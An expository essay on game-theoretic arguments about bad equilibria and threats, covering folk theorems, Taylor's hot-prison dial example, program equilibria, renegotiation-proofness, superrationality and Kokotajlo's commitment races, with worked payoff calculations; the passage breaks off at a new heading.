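A prisoner's minmax payoff is the best they can get when the other 99 all try to make them as hot as possible. The others set their dials to 100, and the prisoner's best defence is to choose 30. The average is then (99 × 100 + 30) / 100, or 99.3 degrees. A constant 99 degrees is slightly better than this for everyone, so it satisfies the folk theorem's conditions.

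Suppose one prisoner turns her dial down to 30 in an ordinary round. The temperature falls from 99 to (99 × 99 + 30) / 100, which is 98.31, so she gains 0.69 degrees. In the next round everyone chooses 100, so the temperature is 1 degree higher than it would have been. The dial goes no lower than 30, and any setting between 30 and 99 brings a smaller gain for the same penalty. So if she cares about the next round at least 0.69 times as much as about this one, she should leave the dial at 99.

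This shows that nobody wants to deviate first. Subgame perfection also requires that the prisoners would turn their dials up to 100 after someone else had deviated. A prisoner who chooses 30 in a punishment round lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees, from 100 to 99.3. But she has gone below the set temperature, so the next round will be 1 degree hotter, at 100 instead of 99.

| Round | Everyone follows the rule | One dial at 30 | Gain now | Loss in the next round |
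|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99 | 98.31 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Punishment | 100 | 99.3 | 0.70 | 1 |

A discount factor of at least 0.7 is therefore enough to make the rule a best reply in both kinds of round. This doesn't require the prisoners to be especially patient, since at 0.7 they care about half as much about the temperature in twenty seconds as about the temperature now. Repeated disobedience doesn't help either. A prisoner who always chooses 30 gets one round at 98.31 and then 99.3 for ever, instead of 99 in every round.

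The rule also works for temperatures other than 99, and lower ones are easier to sustain. If the usual setting is 80 and the punishment is still a round at 100, disobedience makes the next round 20 degrees hotter, and a discount factor of 0.035 is enough. A setting of 99.2 needs a discount factor of 0.875. No setting above 99.3 can last, because a prisoner could do better by choosing 30 in every round.

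### Punishing those who do not punish

One reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* objected that the example can't be subgame perfect, since nobody has a reason to punish once someone has chosen 30. This is true of the version in that post, where a single deviation sends everyone to 100 for ever. A prisoner who refuses to join in then faces nothing worse, so she should turn her dial down and be 0.7 degrees cooler. But in Taylor's version the punishment lasts for one round, and refusing to join in delays the return to 99, which gives each prisoner a reason to punish.

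The rule is Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player rule with a one-round punishment. Their theorem for three or more players doesn't cover the prisoners, who all feel the same temperature, because the theorem requires players' interests to differ enough for the group to reward whoever carried out a punishment. When everyone's payoff is the same, the folk theorem can fail. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two options, and all of them get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. But at least two of any three choices are the same, so whoever made the odd choice could have raised everyone's payoff by matching the others. Even when players randomize, some player can always get at least a quarter, and no subgame perfect equilibrium averages less than that.

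The prisoners can't rescue themselves in this way. When all the dials are at 100, every prisoner is held to the minmax payoff simultaneously, and none of them can get the temperature below 99.3 alone. So we can't infer from shared interests alone that a group will avoid a terrible equilibrium, because that also depends on whether there is always someone who can improve matters by acting alone.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* has a similar example. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. A second rule requires all citizens to unite and kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one. The second rule applies to itself, so a citizen who spares an offender becomes an offender. Like the shopkeeper's "never pay", this one rule covers offences of every order. Alexander's citizens have to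 identify the offender and kill only that person, whereas Taylor's prisoners don't need to know who turned down a dial, because their punishment falls on everyone equally.

In both examples, the clause about non-punishers makes the threat credible, as commitment did in Psy-Kosh's story. Psy-Kosh had to imagine a blackmailer that had modified itself so that it wouldn't reconsider. The prisoners reconsider in every round and each time find that they should go on punishing.

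Repetition can replace commitment in the threat game too. Suppose the threatener can't bind itself and decides whether to punish only after the target refuses. If they play once, tim is right. The threatener loses 1 by punishing and gains nothing, so it won't punish, and a target that knows this won't pay. But suppose they play every day, and the target pays until the threatener lets a refusal pass, then never pays again. After a refusal, the threatener can either punish, losing 1 now but still collecting 3 a day afterward, or save the 1 and collect nothing more. With a discount factor above a quarter, it does better to punish. The target expects this and would rather lose 3 than 10, so it pays.

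This equilibrium is subgame perfect, and it depends on the target following a policy that looks sensible. The target stops paying anyone who fails to carry out a threat, which gives its threatener a reason to carry out every threat. In another subgame perfect equilibrium, the target never pays and the threatener never punishes. Subgame perfection doesn't favour either equilibrium.

This assumes that there is no last round. If the prisoners knew which round was the last, they would all choose 30 in it, since no punishment could follow. Their choices in the round before would then have no influence on the last, so they would choose 30 there too, and so on back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in two-player games this can be prevented by a small chance that a player is "crazy" and will punish even when it is against their interests. If the game is long enough, its equilibria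 can then come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows. Which outcome depends on the kind of craziness the players suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that one might argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the required craziness is.

### Agents that meet only once

Many of the threats in the LessWrong discussion happen once, between strangers. Agents that can read each other's policies don't need repetition, because a policy can respond to another policy directly. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with itself. He calls a stable pair of programs that read each other a program equilibrium.

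*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the simplest example. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submitted anything else, the other's program would defect, so neither wants to change.

The same trick works for threats. Suppose that both the threatener and the target submit the following program, which contains instructions for either role:

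- If the other player's program is identical to this one, threaten when playing the threatener, and pay when playing the target.
- If it isn't identical, then threaten and punish any refusal when playing the threatener, and refuse when playing the target.

The threatener gets 3 and the target gets −3, and neither can gain by submitting a different program. If the target did, it would still face the threat and could only choose between losing 3 and losing 10. If the threatener did, the target would refuse, and the threatener would get 0 at best. Writing both roles into one program also avoids a practical problem, since two separate programs would each have to contain the full text of the other.

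The dial example also works in a single round. Each prisoner submits a program that chooses 99 if the other 99 programs are copies of it, and otherwise chooses 100. A prisoner who submitted a different program could get 99.3 degrees at best, so they all submit this one and the temperature is 99 degrees.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved the general result for two players. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, a lawyer with instructions or a published promise to match a competitor's prices. Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the other player's device instead of the move it produces. They also require commitment to be voluntary, so a player can always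 choose an ordinary move that the other player's device cannot detect in advance. Even so, for any finite two-player game there is a set of devices whose equilibria include every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least its minmax payoff.

To reach all of these outcomes in a single meeting, the players need a way to take turns, as they did in the five-day cycle. Kalai and colleagues use a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player submits a number between 0 and 1 along with its device, and the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If either player picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever number the other picks.

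We can use this lottery to rebuild the five-day cycle for agents that meet once. If their devices specify the same plan, a result below 0.6 means no threat, a result between 0.6 and 0.8 means a threat and a payment, and a higher result means a threat, a refusal and punishment. If the devices specify different plans, the threatener makes a threat, the target refuses, and the threatener punishes it. The threatener expects 0.4 from the lottery and would get at most 0 by changing its device. The target expects −2.6 and would get at most −3 by changing its own. So both keep their devices, and one meeting in five ends in mutual conflict, even though neither agent has misjudged the other or lost a race to commit first. This is closer to the outcome that Psy-Kosh feared than anything in the threat game's table, although the conflict still can't happen every time.

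Kalai and colleagues extend their technique to more than two players and compare it with Tennenholtz's result, in which the programs randomize independently. In one of their games, players who share equally can get at most 3⅛ each in his equilibria, but can get 5 each with the lottery. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* later extended the approach to agents with private information. It includes a folk theorem for agents that can promise to disclose what they know if the other side makes a suitable commitment.

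Some of these equilibria are very fragile. The copy-checking program treats an opponent as an enemy if its code differs by a single character, so Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that it has much practical relevance. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. These programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike. This brittleness makes the one-round dial arrangement and the lottery less worrying, since independently designed agents are unlikely to submit matching code. The plain threat equilibrium remains just as worrying, because a threatener that threatens everyone and a target that pays everyone don't need to recognize each other's code.

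### Whether anyone would get there

Many readers of Taylor's example could see why one prisoner wouldn't turn down her dial if everyone else was following the rule, but not why anyone would have adopted a rule that punishes people for making the room cooler. One reader of *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* asked why the prisoners would all announce this policy if they could announce policies beforehand. The reader could imagine a sadistic ruler imposing it. Another possibility was that the prison had once been freezing, when choosing 99 would have helped everyone and been worth enforcing, and that the rule had outlived its purpose.

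Another reader simulated agents who could always choose 30, always choose 100, choose at random or follow the rule. In each round, each agent had a one-in-eight chance of picking a strategy again, and better-rewarded strategies were more likely to be picked. In all ten runs, every agent ended up at 30 within 10,000 steps. This supports the suspicion that learners who start from a random mixture won't drift into the hot equilibrium. Someone asked in reply how long agents would take to leave that equilibrium if they all started in it, which is closer to the prisoners' situation, but the simulation didn't cover that case.

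A defender of the view can accept all of this. Eliaz (2003) quotes Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, which describes a Nash equilibrium as a steady state where the players are right about what the others will do and respond rationally. This description doesn't cover how the players came by those expectations. The folk theorem implies that if the prisoners all expect one another to follow the rule, none of them makes a mistake by following it. It doesn't give the probability that they will come to expect this, and most outcomes that it allows will never happen anywhere. *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* likewise treats Nash equilibrium as a formalism that predicts behaviour well in some games and badly in others.

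Yudkowsky's question about why threateners would exist is a fair one about how threats begin, which the folk theorem doesn't explain. But he also needs threats to stop once agents become wise, and the dial example counts against that. Even if the prisoners had adopted their rule through some ancient mistake, and all came to understand this perfectly, each would still do best to choose 99 as long as she expected the rest to do the same.

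The dominance argument that worked in the threat game's table doesn't eliminate the prisoners' rule either. One reader proposed a gentler policy of choosing 99 until someone deviates and then 30 for ever. The poster agreed that this weakly dominates choosing 100 for ever. It would if the other prisoners ignored who joined in the punishment. But suppose they follow Taylor's one-round rule and one of them deviates once by mistake. A gentle prisoner then keeps choosing below the set temperature, so the set temperature stays at 100 and she gets 99.3 degrees for ever. A prisoner who switches to 100 for good gets one round at 100 and then 99.01 in every later round, since the others go back to 99. If she is patient, she does better than the gentle prisoner. In repeated play the others can reward harshness, so harsh policies are much harder to eliminate.

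A more damaging objection is that subgame perfection requires the prisoners to keep expecting obedience whatever they have seen. If one of them has chosen 30 a thousand times in a row, the others must still believe that she will follow the rule next time. Otherwise they would expect the set temperature to stay at 100 whatever they did, and they would have no reason to keep punishing. The threatener in the daily game has the same problem. It punishes each refusal because it expects payment tomorrow, which is a strange thing to expect after a hundred refusals. One of the speakers in Taylor's dialogue concedes the point and suggests that agents who learn each other's actual habits might behave differently. So a target that keeps refusing might make a threatener give up, if the threatener can learn. But the target loses 10 with each refusal, and it would have to keep refusing without knowing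 how long the threatener will take to learn.

Taylor's dialogue also argues that giving players a costly way to hurt each other lowers their minmax payoffs, which makes more bad equilibria possible without adding any good ones. The threat game is an example. If the threatener could not punish, the target could always secure 0 by refusing, and the only possible equilibrium payoffs would be 0 for both. The two peaceful equilibria need no punishment, and the option to punish only adds ways for the target to lose. But not all punishment is harmful. Patient players can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because each will stop cooperating if the other defects, and the folk theorem covers that equilibrium as well as Taylor's.

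The view is also limited because the test for a Nash equilibrium changes one agent's policy and holds all the others fixed, so the folk theorems don't cover cases where two or more prisoners turn down their dials together. A logical decision theorist would add that holding the others fixed is wrong when they run the same decision procedure. If a hundred copies of one functional agent were in the cages and knew it, each would imagine all the dials moving with its own and choose 30. The view is most secure for agents who reason independently of one another. For them, every outcome in the folk theorem's range is consistent with everyone being rational and fully informed, so something else must determine which one occurs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination because there are so many of them. Conitzer and Oesterheld think designers of AI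 systems should confront the problem directly, because agents that each aim for a different equilibrium may not reach any of them.

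## The view that a stricter notion of equilibrium excludes them

If one prisoner turns her dial down to 30, the other ninety-nine can make her regret it, but they can't do the same to two. If two prisoners hold their dials at 30 for good and everyone else responds with 100, the temperature settles at 98.6 degrees, below the 99 they had before. Taylor's arrangement counts as a Nash equilibrium only because the definition considers one deviator at a time. Several game theorists have proposed definitions that also consider groups, and on those definitions rational agents who can act together would never stay in the hot prison.

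### How many prisoners it takes

Robert Aumann introduced the strictest of these definitions in 1959. A coalition is any group of players, from a single player to everyone. Aumann (1960) explains in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* that a set of policies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their policies while everyone else keeps theirs. Since a single player counts as a coalition, every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

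Suppose *k* prisoners hold their dials at 30 and the rest choose 100. The temperature is then (100 × (100 − *k*) + 30*k*) / 100, or 100 − 0.7*k*. The dials go no higher than 100, so *k* prisoners can keep the temperature at or below this level whatever rule the others follow.

| Usual temperature | Smallest group that gains by holding at 30 | Temperature it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2 | 98.6 |
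| 98 | 3 | 97.9 |
| 80 | 29 | 79.7 |
| 65 | 51 | 64.3 |
| 31 | 99 | 30.7 |

The cooler the equilibrium, the more prisoners must deviate together to benefit. But all hundred prisoners together can always lower the temperature to 30 degrees, so no hotter arrangement is a strong equilibrium. Everyone choosing 30 is a strong equilibrium, because no coalition can make the prison cooler.

Aumann proved a general result of this kind for players who repeat a game forever and care only about their average payoff. He calls an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can stop its members from all getting more. The payoffs of acceptable outcomes are exactly the payoffs of strong equilibria in the repeated game. Aumann thought a long-run steady state would have to be acceptable, since players would tend to move away from anything else.

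It is less clear how the prisoners would start moving. A prisoner who holds her dial at 30 alone has to put up with 99.3 degrees until somebody joins her. This is a small sacrifice when the equilibrium is 99 degrees, and the follow-up post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* points out that it already triggers the full penalty. Once the set temperature is stuck at 100, any other prisoner can turn her dial down to 30 and be 0.7 degrees cooler without making the next round worse.

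A few stubborn prisoners can break the equilibrium at 99 degrees, but the post goes on to design a milder one that can survive them. The set temperature is normally 99 − *m*, and it rises by one degree in the next round for each prisoner who disobeys, up to 100. If *m* is 10, the prisoners normally sit at 89 degrees, and one rebel raises the set temperature to 90. A second prisoner who joined her would lower the temperature by 0.6 degrees but raise it by about 1 in the next round, so he has no reason to join. The set temperature reaches 100 only when eleven prisoners are holding at 30, and by then the actual temperature is 92.3. Five more would have to join before the prisoners were better off than when they all obeyed.

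Strong equilibrium is so demanding that many games have none. A Prisoner's Dilemma played once has none, because the pair would gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and each would then gain by defecting. Moreno and Wooders (1996) object that an agreement shouldn't have to withstand a deviation that some of its own members would then abandon. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, had already proposed a weaker test for this reason. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition could gain by a further deviation that is also self-enforcing. Mutual defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma passes, because each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate.

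The prisoners' revolt wouldn't collapse. If one of the two rebels went back to the rule, she would have to turn her dial up to 100, because her partner's dial keeps the set temperature there. That would make the prison 0.7 degrees hotter and gain her nothing, so she does better to stay at 30. The arrangement at 99 therefore fails the gentler test too. So does every other arrangement above 30 degrees, since all hundred prisoners could agree to choose 30 and none would want to leave that agreement.

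Bernheim and colleagues assume that players can discuss their strategies freely but can't make binding commitments. Prisoners who can't talk may never learn that anyone else would join a revolt. In Alexander's country of electric shocks, citizens must kill anyone who speaks out against a rule, so organizing a revolt is already an offence. Coalition-proofness counts against that equilibrium only if enough citizens can conspire before the others find out.

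### Forgiving the offender

Subgame perfection requires that no single player wants to back out of a punishment, but the players might still agree to drop it if they could talk it over. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players would carry out a punishment that hurts them all. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual way to sustain cooperation is to threaten permanent mutual defection. But a player who cheats once can propose that they overlook it and go on cooperating, and the other would gain by agreeing.

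A continuation is what the players' policies prescribe from some point in the game onward. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for every player than another. If one were, the players would switch to it whenever they were supposed to follow the worse one.

The dial arrangement is not an equilibrium in the stricter sense. After somebody disobeys, everybody, including the ninety-nine who are supposed to do the punishing, would rather skip the punishment round and go straight back to 99. If the prisoners will always agree to skip it, disobedience goes unpunished.

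Farrell and Maskin deal with two players, but their argument extends easily to a hundred prisoners who all feel the same temperature. If one continuation is better than another for one prisoner, it is better for all of them. A renegotiation-proof rule must therefore offer equally good futures after every history, so the prisoners have no way to punish anybody. Each prisoner then considers only the present round and chooses 30. This result is stronger than the one from the arithmetic of revolts because it applies whatever the usual temperature is, ruling out an arrangement at 40 degrees as well as one at 99.

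Not all punishments fail the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheater can make amends by cooperating for a while as the victim defects. The victim gets the highest payoff in the game during this time, so the victim won't agree to end it early. Farrell and Maskin's main theorem generalizes the idea. Sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome if, for each of them, there is a punishment that leaves the offender worse off than the outcome does, even if the offender resists, and leaves the other player no worse off. (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a faulty step in the proof thirty years later. In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (2019), they give a correct proof under slightly more demanding conditions.)

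The weak test excludes bad punishments more reliably than bad outcomes. Two players pass it if they defect forever whatever happens, because their policies have only one continuation and they have nothing better to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, which also excludes an equilibrium if one of its continuations is worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no equilibrium that passes the strong version.

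Both versions assume that players accept any proposal that would benefit them all. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, question this by making proposals part of the game. After each round, one of two players may get a chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or rejects. Suppose that, by convention, rejecting an improper proposal gives a player a better future than the proposal offers and leaves the proposer worse off. Players will then reject such proposals, so neither will make one. Safronov and Strulovici compare such a proposal to a bribe, which would benefit both parties but which an official may do better to expose.

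The five-day cycle in the threat game shows how much this matters. On the morning of the fifth day, when mutual conflict is due, both players would rather restart the cycle, so it isn't weakly renegotiation-proof. But suppose either player can refuse the other's proposal to restart, and that refusing earns the threatener a long run of daily payments or the target a long run of peace. Then neither player proposes restarting, and the conflict goes ahead.

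Renegotiation of this kind excludes almost nothing in the repeated threat game. According to Safronov and Strulovici's theorem, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than both its minmax payoff and its payoff when the other player gets its best possible result. In the threat game these two payoffs are the same, 0 for the threatener and −3 for the target. So patient players can sustain average payoffs like the cycle's, 0.4 and −2.6, and nearly all the others the folk theorem allows.

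When two players' interests coincide completely, however, Safronov and Strulovici show that only the best outcome survives renegotiation. Neither player can be rewarded for rejecting a good proposal, because nothing is better for either of them than the outcome they both want. So renegotiation is a strong argument against the hot prison, where everyone wants the same thing, but a weak one where players' interests conflict.

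### Moving together without a meeting

Agents who never meet or talk might still make the same choice if they reason alike. *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter 1985) argues for this with an example from arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, every ideally rational player should likewise reach the same answer. Each player can then ask which choice is better for her if everyone makes it, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way, rely on one another to do so, and rely on one another's reliance.

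Superrational prisoners would all choose 30, just as copies of one functional agent would. Hofstadter's idea is a precursor of the logical decision theories, but he infers that the players will choose alike only from their all being rational, which is a much bigger leap than inferring it from identical code.

Hofstadter tried his argument out on twenty friends, and the results show that bright people don't automatically reason alike or expect others to. His letter told them that they were all very bright. Each sent him a single choice, to be played against the other nineteen in a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. They would have received $57 each if all had cooperated and $19 each if all had defected. Fourteen defected and received $43 each, and the six cooperators received $15 each. Several of the cooperators gave reasons unrelated to his argument. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't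 want a scientific magazine to report that he had defected. One defector told Hofstadter that his own choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed, as the Nash test does.

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised a harder case. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining looks obviously right until you suspect that somebody might waver. Then you waver yourself, and realize that the others must be wavering for the same reason. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and thinks that clever people would give in to it faster.

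With the dials, a prisoner needs less confidence in the others. Suppose she sets her own dial to 30 and thinks that each of the other ninety-nine will do the same with probability *p*, while those who don't will choose 100. She expects a temperature of 100 − 0.7 × (1 + 99*p*). This is below 99 if *p* is more than about 0.4 per cent, so she needs very little confidence in the others to revolt against an equilibrium at 99 degrees. To improve on an equilibrium at 65 degrees, she needs *p* to be above about 49 per cent. A superrational prisoner with ordinary doubts about the others would escape the worst equilibria but might stay in the milder ones.

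Agents that can read one another's programs can replace some of this faith with proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. The proof uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, it is therefore provable, and both cooperate.

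A hundred programs could escape the dial trap in the same way if each chose 30 when it found a proof that all the others would too, and 99 otherwise. This avoids the brittleness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies, which Barasz and colleagues think would lead to something like war between incompatible cliques. But it still depends on the programs being designed to look for the good outcome, and programs that choose 99 whatever they can prove would stay in the trap.

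In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described a way out of a bad equilibrium that doesn't require everyone to reason alike, and called it the "secret handshake". Imagine a population whose members meet in pairs and are stuck in such an equilibrium. A few newcomers arrive who give a signal that the residents don't react to. The newcomers treat residents as residents treat one another, but when two newcomers meet, they recognize the signal and switch to something better for both. They never do worse than the residents and sometimes do better, so they become more common over time.

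In the prison, newcomers can't do better than residents, because everyone feels the same temperature. A handshake could still solve the pioneer's problem. Taylor's rule punishes only settings below the set temperature, so a prisoner can safely turn her dial up to 100 for a round, which makes the prison a hundredth of a degree hotter. If the thermometer reads 99.02, two prisoners have signalled, and they can turn down their dials together in the next round without either going first. The same method works at 65 degrees once fifty-one have signalled. They can trust the signal, because nobody gains by giving it and then staying out of the revolt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, an impostor who gives the signal and then defects does better than those who honour it, so cooperation among handshakers can collapse again.

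### Why extortion survives

All these ways out require an alternative that everyone in the group prefers, and the threat equilibrium has none. Neither player gains by switching alone, and they can't both gain by switching together, because the threatener already gets 3, the most it can get in this game. So (Unconditional, Pay) is both strong and coalition-proof. The two peaceful equilibria also pass both tests, since the target can't get more than 0. The stricter definitions therefore exclude none of the threat game's Nash equilibria.

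Stricter notions do exclude some equilibria when the players repeat the game. By Aumann's theorem, a strong equilibrium of the repeated game must give the threatener an average of at least 0 and the target at least −3, and must leave no way for both to do better. Regular conflict breaks the last condition, since both would gain by replacing a day of conflict with a day of peace. Every rate of payment from 0 to 3 a day is still possible. For example, the players can alternate between a day of peace and a day of payment. Each day's play is an equilibrium of the single game, so they need no extra punishment to keep to the plan, and any change that helps one of them hurts the other. This plan is renegotiation-proof by Farrell and Maskin's definition, but the wasteful five-day cycle isn't.

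Renegotiation may not save a target that refuses to pay. Once the target has refused, punishment would hurt both sides, so both would rather avoid it. If the threatener hasn't bound itself and the two can talk first, the target can offer to resume paying tomorrow if it isn't punished today. But if that offer always works, the target can refuse every day, so a threatener that foresees this has a reason not to negotiate. Under Unconditional, the threatener has already settled whether to punish, so renegotiation can't change its decision.

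Targets can sometimes protect themselves by acting together, but only if the threatener cannot punish them all. Suppose that one threatener demands payment from a hundred targets and can punish only twenty, chosen at random from those who refuse. If *k* targets refuse, each loses 200/*k* on average, which is less than the 3 each would lose by paying once *k* reaches 67. A group of that size gains by refusing together, and none of its members would do better by giving in. If the threatener can punish everybody, a hundred refusers lose 10 each, so they are worse off than if they had all paid. In that case the extortion passes the stricter tests however many victims there are, because the tests hold the threatener's policy fixed while the victims change theirs.

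Superrationality doesn't obviously help the target either. Hofstadter's argument assumes that the players are in symmetrical positions, and a threatener and its target are not. A threatener that knows its role can agree that all rational threateners would do the same thing, and conclude that they should all choose Unconditional.

We can restore the symmetry by supposing that identical agents choose a policy for both roles before they learn which one they will have. If each role is equally likely, an agent that always extorts as threatener and pays as target gets 3 half the time and −3 the other half, so it averages 0. An agent that never threatens also averages 0 among others like itself. Even in this very favourable case, identical agents have no reason to prefer a policy of never threatening. If Robson's newcomers leave one another alone and otherwise behave like the extorting residents,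 they also average 0, the same as the residents, so they have no advantage that would make them spread.

A small imperfection is enough to break the tie between extortion and peace. Suppose one payment in ten fails to arrive and the threatener then carries out its threat. Each failure lowers the pair's combined payoff by 11, so extorting agents average −0.55 per encounter and would do better to agree on peace. If making a threat also lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.2, the average falls by another 0.1. But the tie breaks the other way if the threatener values what it takes at 4 while the target loses only 3. Agents who don't yet know their roles would then average 0.5 under perfect extortion and choose it over peace. Condemning the threat equilibrium itself requires a reason to prefer some efficient divisions of the payoffs to others, and none of these tests provides one.

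## The view that refusing and threatening are symmetrical commitments

In the threat game, each player does best by committing to a policy before the other chooses. Several people who have worked on the problem conclude that a target that commits to Ignore and a threatener that commits to Unconditional are doing the same thing. Each stops responding to the other and hopes the other will keep responding to it. If they are right, an argument for refusing whatever the threatener does can be turned into an argument for threatening whatever the target does.

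### Bullies and cowards

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, uses "consequentialist" in a narrower sense than usual, for an agent that chooses actions entirely for their expected consequences and doesn't care how its options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever it expects refusing to be worse, even if the threatener created the situation on purpose. It also makes threats whenever it expects them to work. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards and bullies. Both behaviors come from choosing the best available option given what others will do.

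Agents like this have a reason to commit before they learn what others have committed to. A situation where every agent gains by doing so is called a commitment race. The game of Chicken is an example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because her opponent can now only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

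In Kokotajlo's post, whether an agent commits "before" another depends on how much it has learned about the others when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that works out its opponent's commitment by pure thought, and then adjusts to it, has moved second even if the opponent hasn't been built yet. So an agent in a race to commit may gain by committing before it has thought very hard, which is when it is most likely to commit to something stupid. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

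Commitments can clash even when everyone means well. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about which requests are reasonable. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of some material, and the second AI can use only 5 of them. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the highest product of gains, which gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get. Since the first could get 10 and the second 5, the first receives about 6.7 and the second 3.3. If the first AI considers Kalai-Smorodinsky fair and the second considers Nash fair, they will demand 6.7 and 5, which is more than the 10 units available. Each will then see the other as a bully, which it has already committed to punish.

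Much of this predates the discussion of AI. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of its own freedom. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $15,000 to its seller, so any price in between would suit them both. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 or else forfeit $5,000. He would now rather walk away than pay more than $16,000, so a seller who learns of the bet does best to accept that price. Schelling also saw that if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, there will be no deal.

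Schelling's buyer has to tell the seller about his bet. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought this need for communication offered a solution, because a driver can defeat an opponent's trick of throwing out the steering wheel by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment. The driver resolves to act on what she already expects, and hopes that her opponent will notice and adapt. In his view, races get worse among agents that can predict one another, because a blindfolded driver can't stop others from working out what she will do.

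### A third policy for the target

The target in the first table had to treat all threateners alike. Now suppose it can inspect a threatener's policy before replying. It can then adopt a third policy, Conditional, under which it pays Unconditional threateners and ignores all others.

| | Pay | Ignore | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Selective** | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
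| **Unconditional** | (3, −3) | (−1, −10) | (3, −3) |

Conditional weakly dominates the target's old policies, Pay and Ignore, because it never does worse than either and sometimes does better. It loses nothing to a Selective threatener, where Pay would lose 3, and it loses 3 to an Unconditional threatener, where Ignore would lose 10. But the threatener's best response to Conditional is Unconditional, which earns 3, while Never and Selective earn 0. The target therefore loses 3, the same as if it had paid everyone.

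This reverses the dominance argument for ignoring threats. Selective now does worse than Unconditional against one of the target's policies, so we can't begin by eliminating Unconditional. Eliminating weakly dominated policies from the larger table, in any order, always leaves an Unconditional threatener and a target that pays.

The two peaceful equilibria, (Selective, Ignore) and (Never, Ignore), remain, since neither player gains by moving away from either. But they are less secure than before. A target in one of them can switch to Conditional without losing anything, and it will want to if it thinks it might meet an Unconditional threatener. Once it has switched, the threatener gains by becoming Unconditional.

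Conditional also shows the problem with a common reply to Kokotajlo. The reply is that agents can avoid foolish commitments by building in exceptions. For example, an agent might commit to refuse all threats unless it learns some fact that would have changed its mind. Kokotajlo answered that choosing the exceptions takes thought, and that while thinking, the agent may realize that some threateners will punish it whatever it commits to. A cowardly agent then makes an exception for them, and they get what they wanted.

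For four of the policies in the table, the result depends on which side responds to the other. Selective responds to the target's policy and Conditional responds to the threatener's, while Unconditional and Ignore respond to nothing. When only one side responds, that side gives way, so Selective leaves an ignorer alone and Conditional pays an Unconditional threatener. When Unconditional meets Ignore, neither side gives way and there is conflict. When Selective meets Conditional, there is peace until the threatener notices that it could do better by no longer responding.

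### Policies that answer policies

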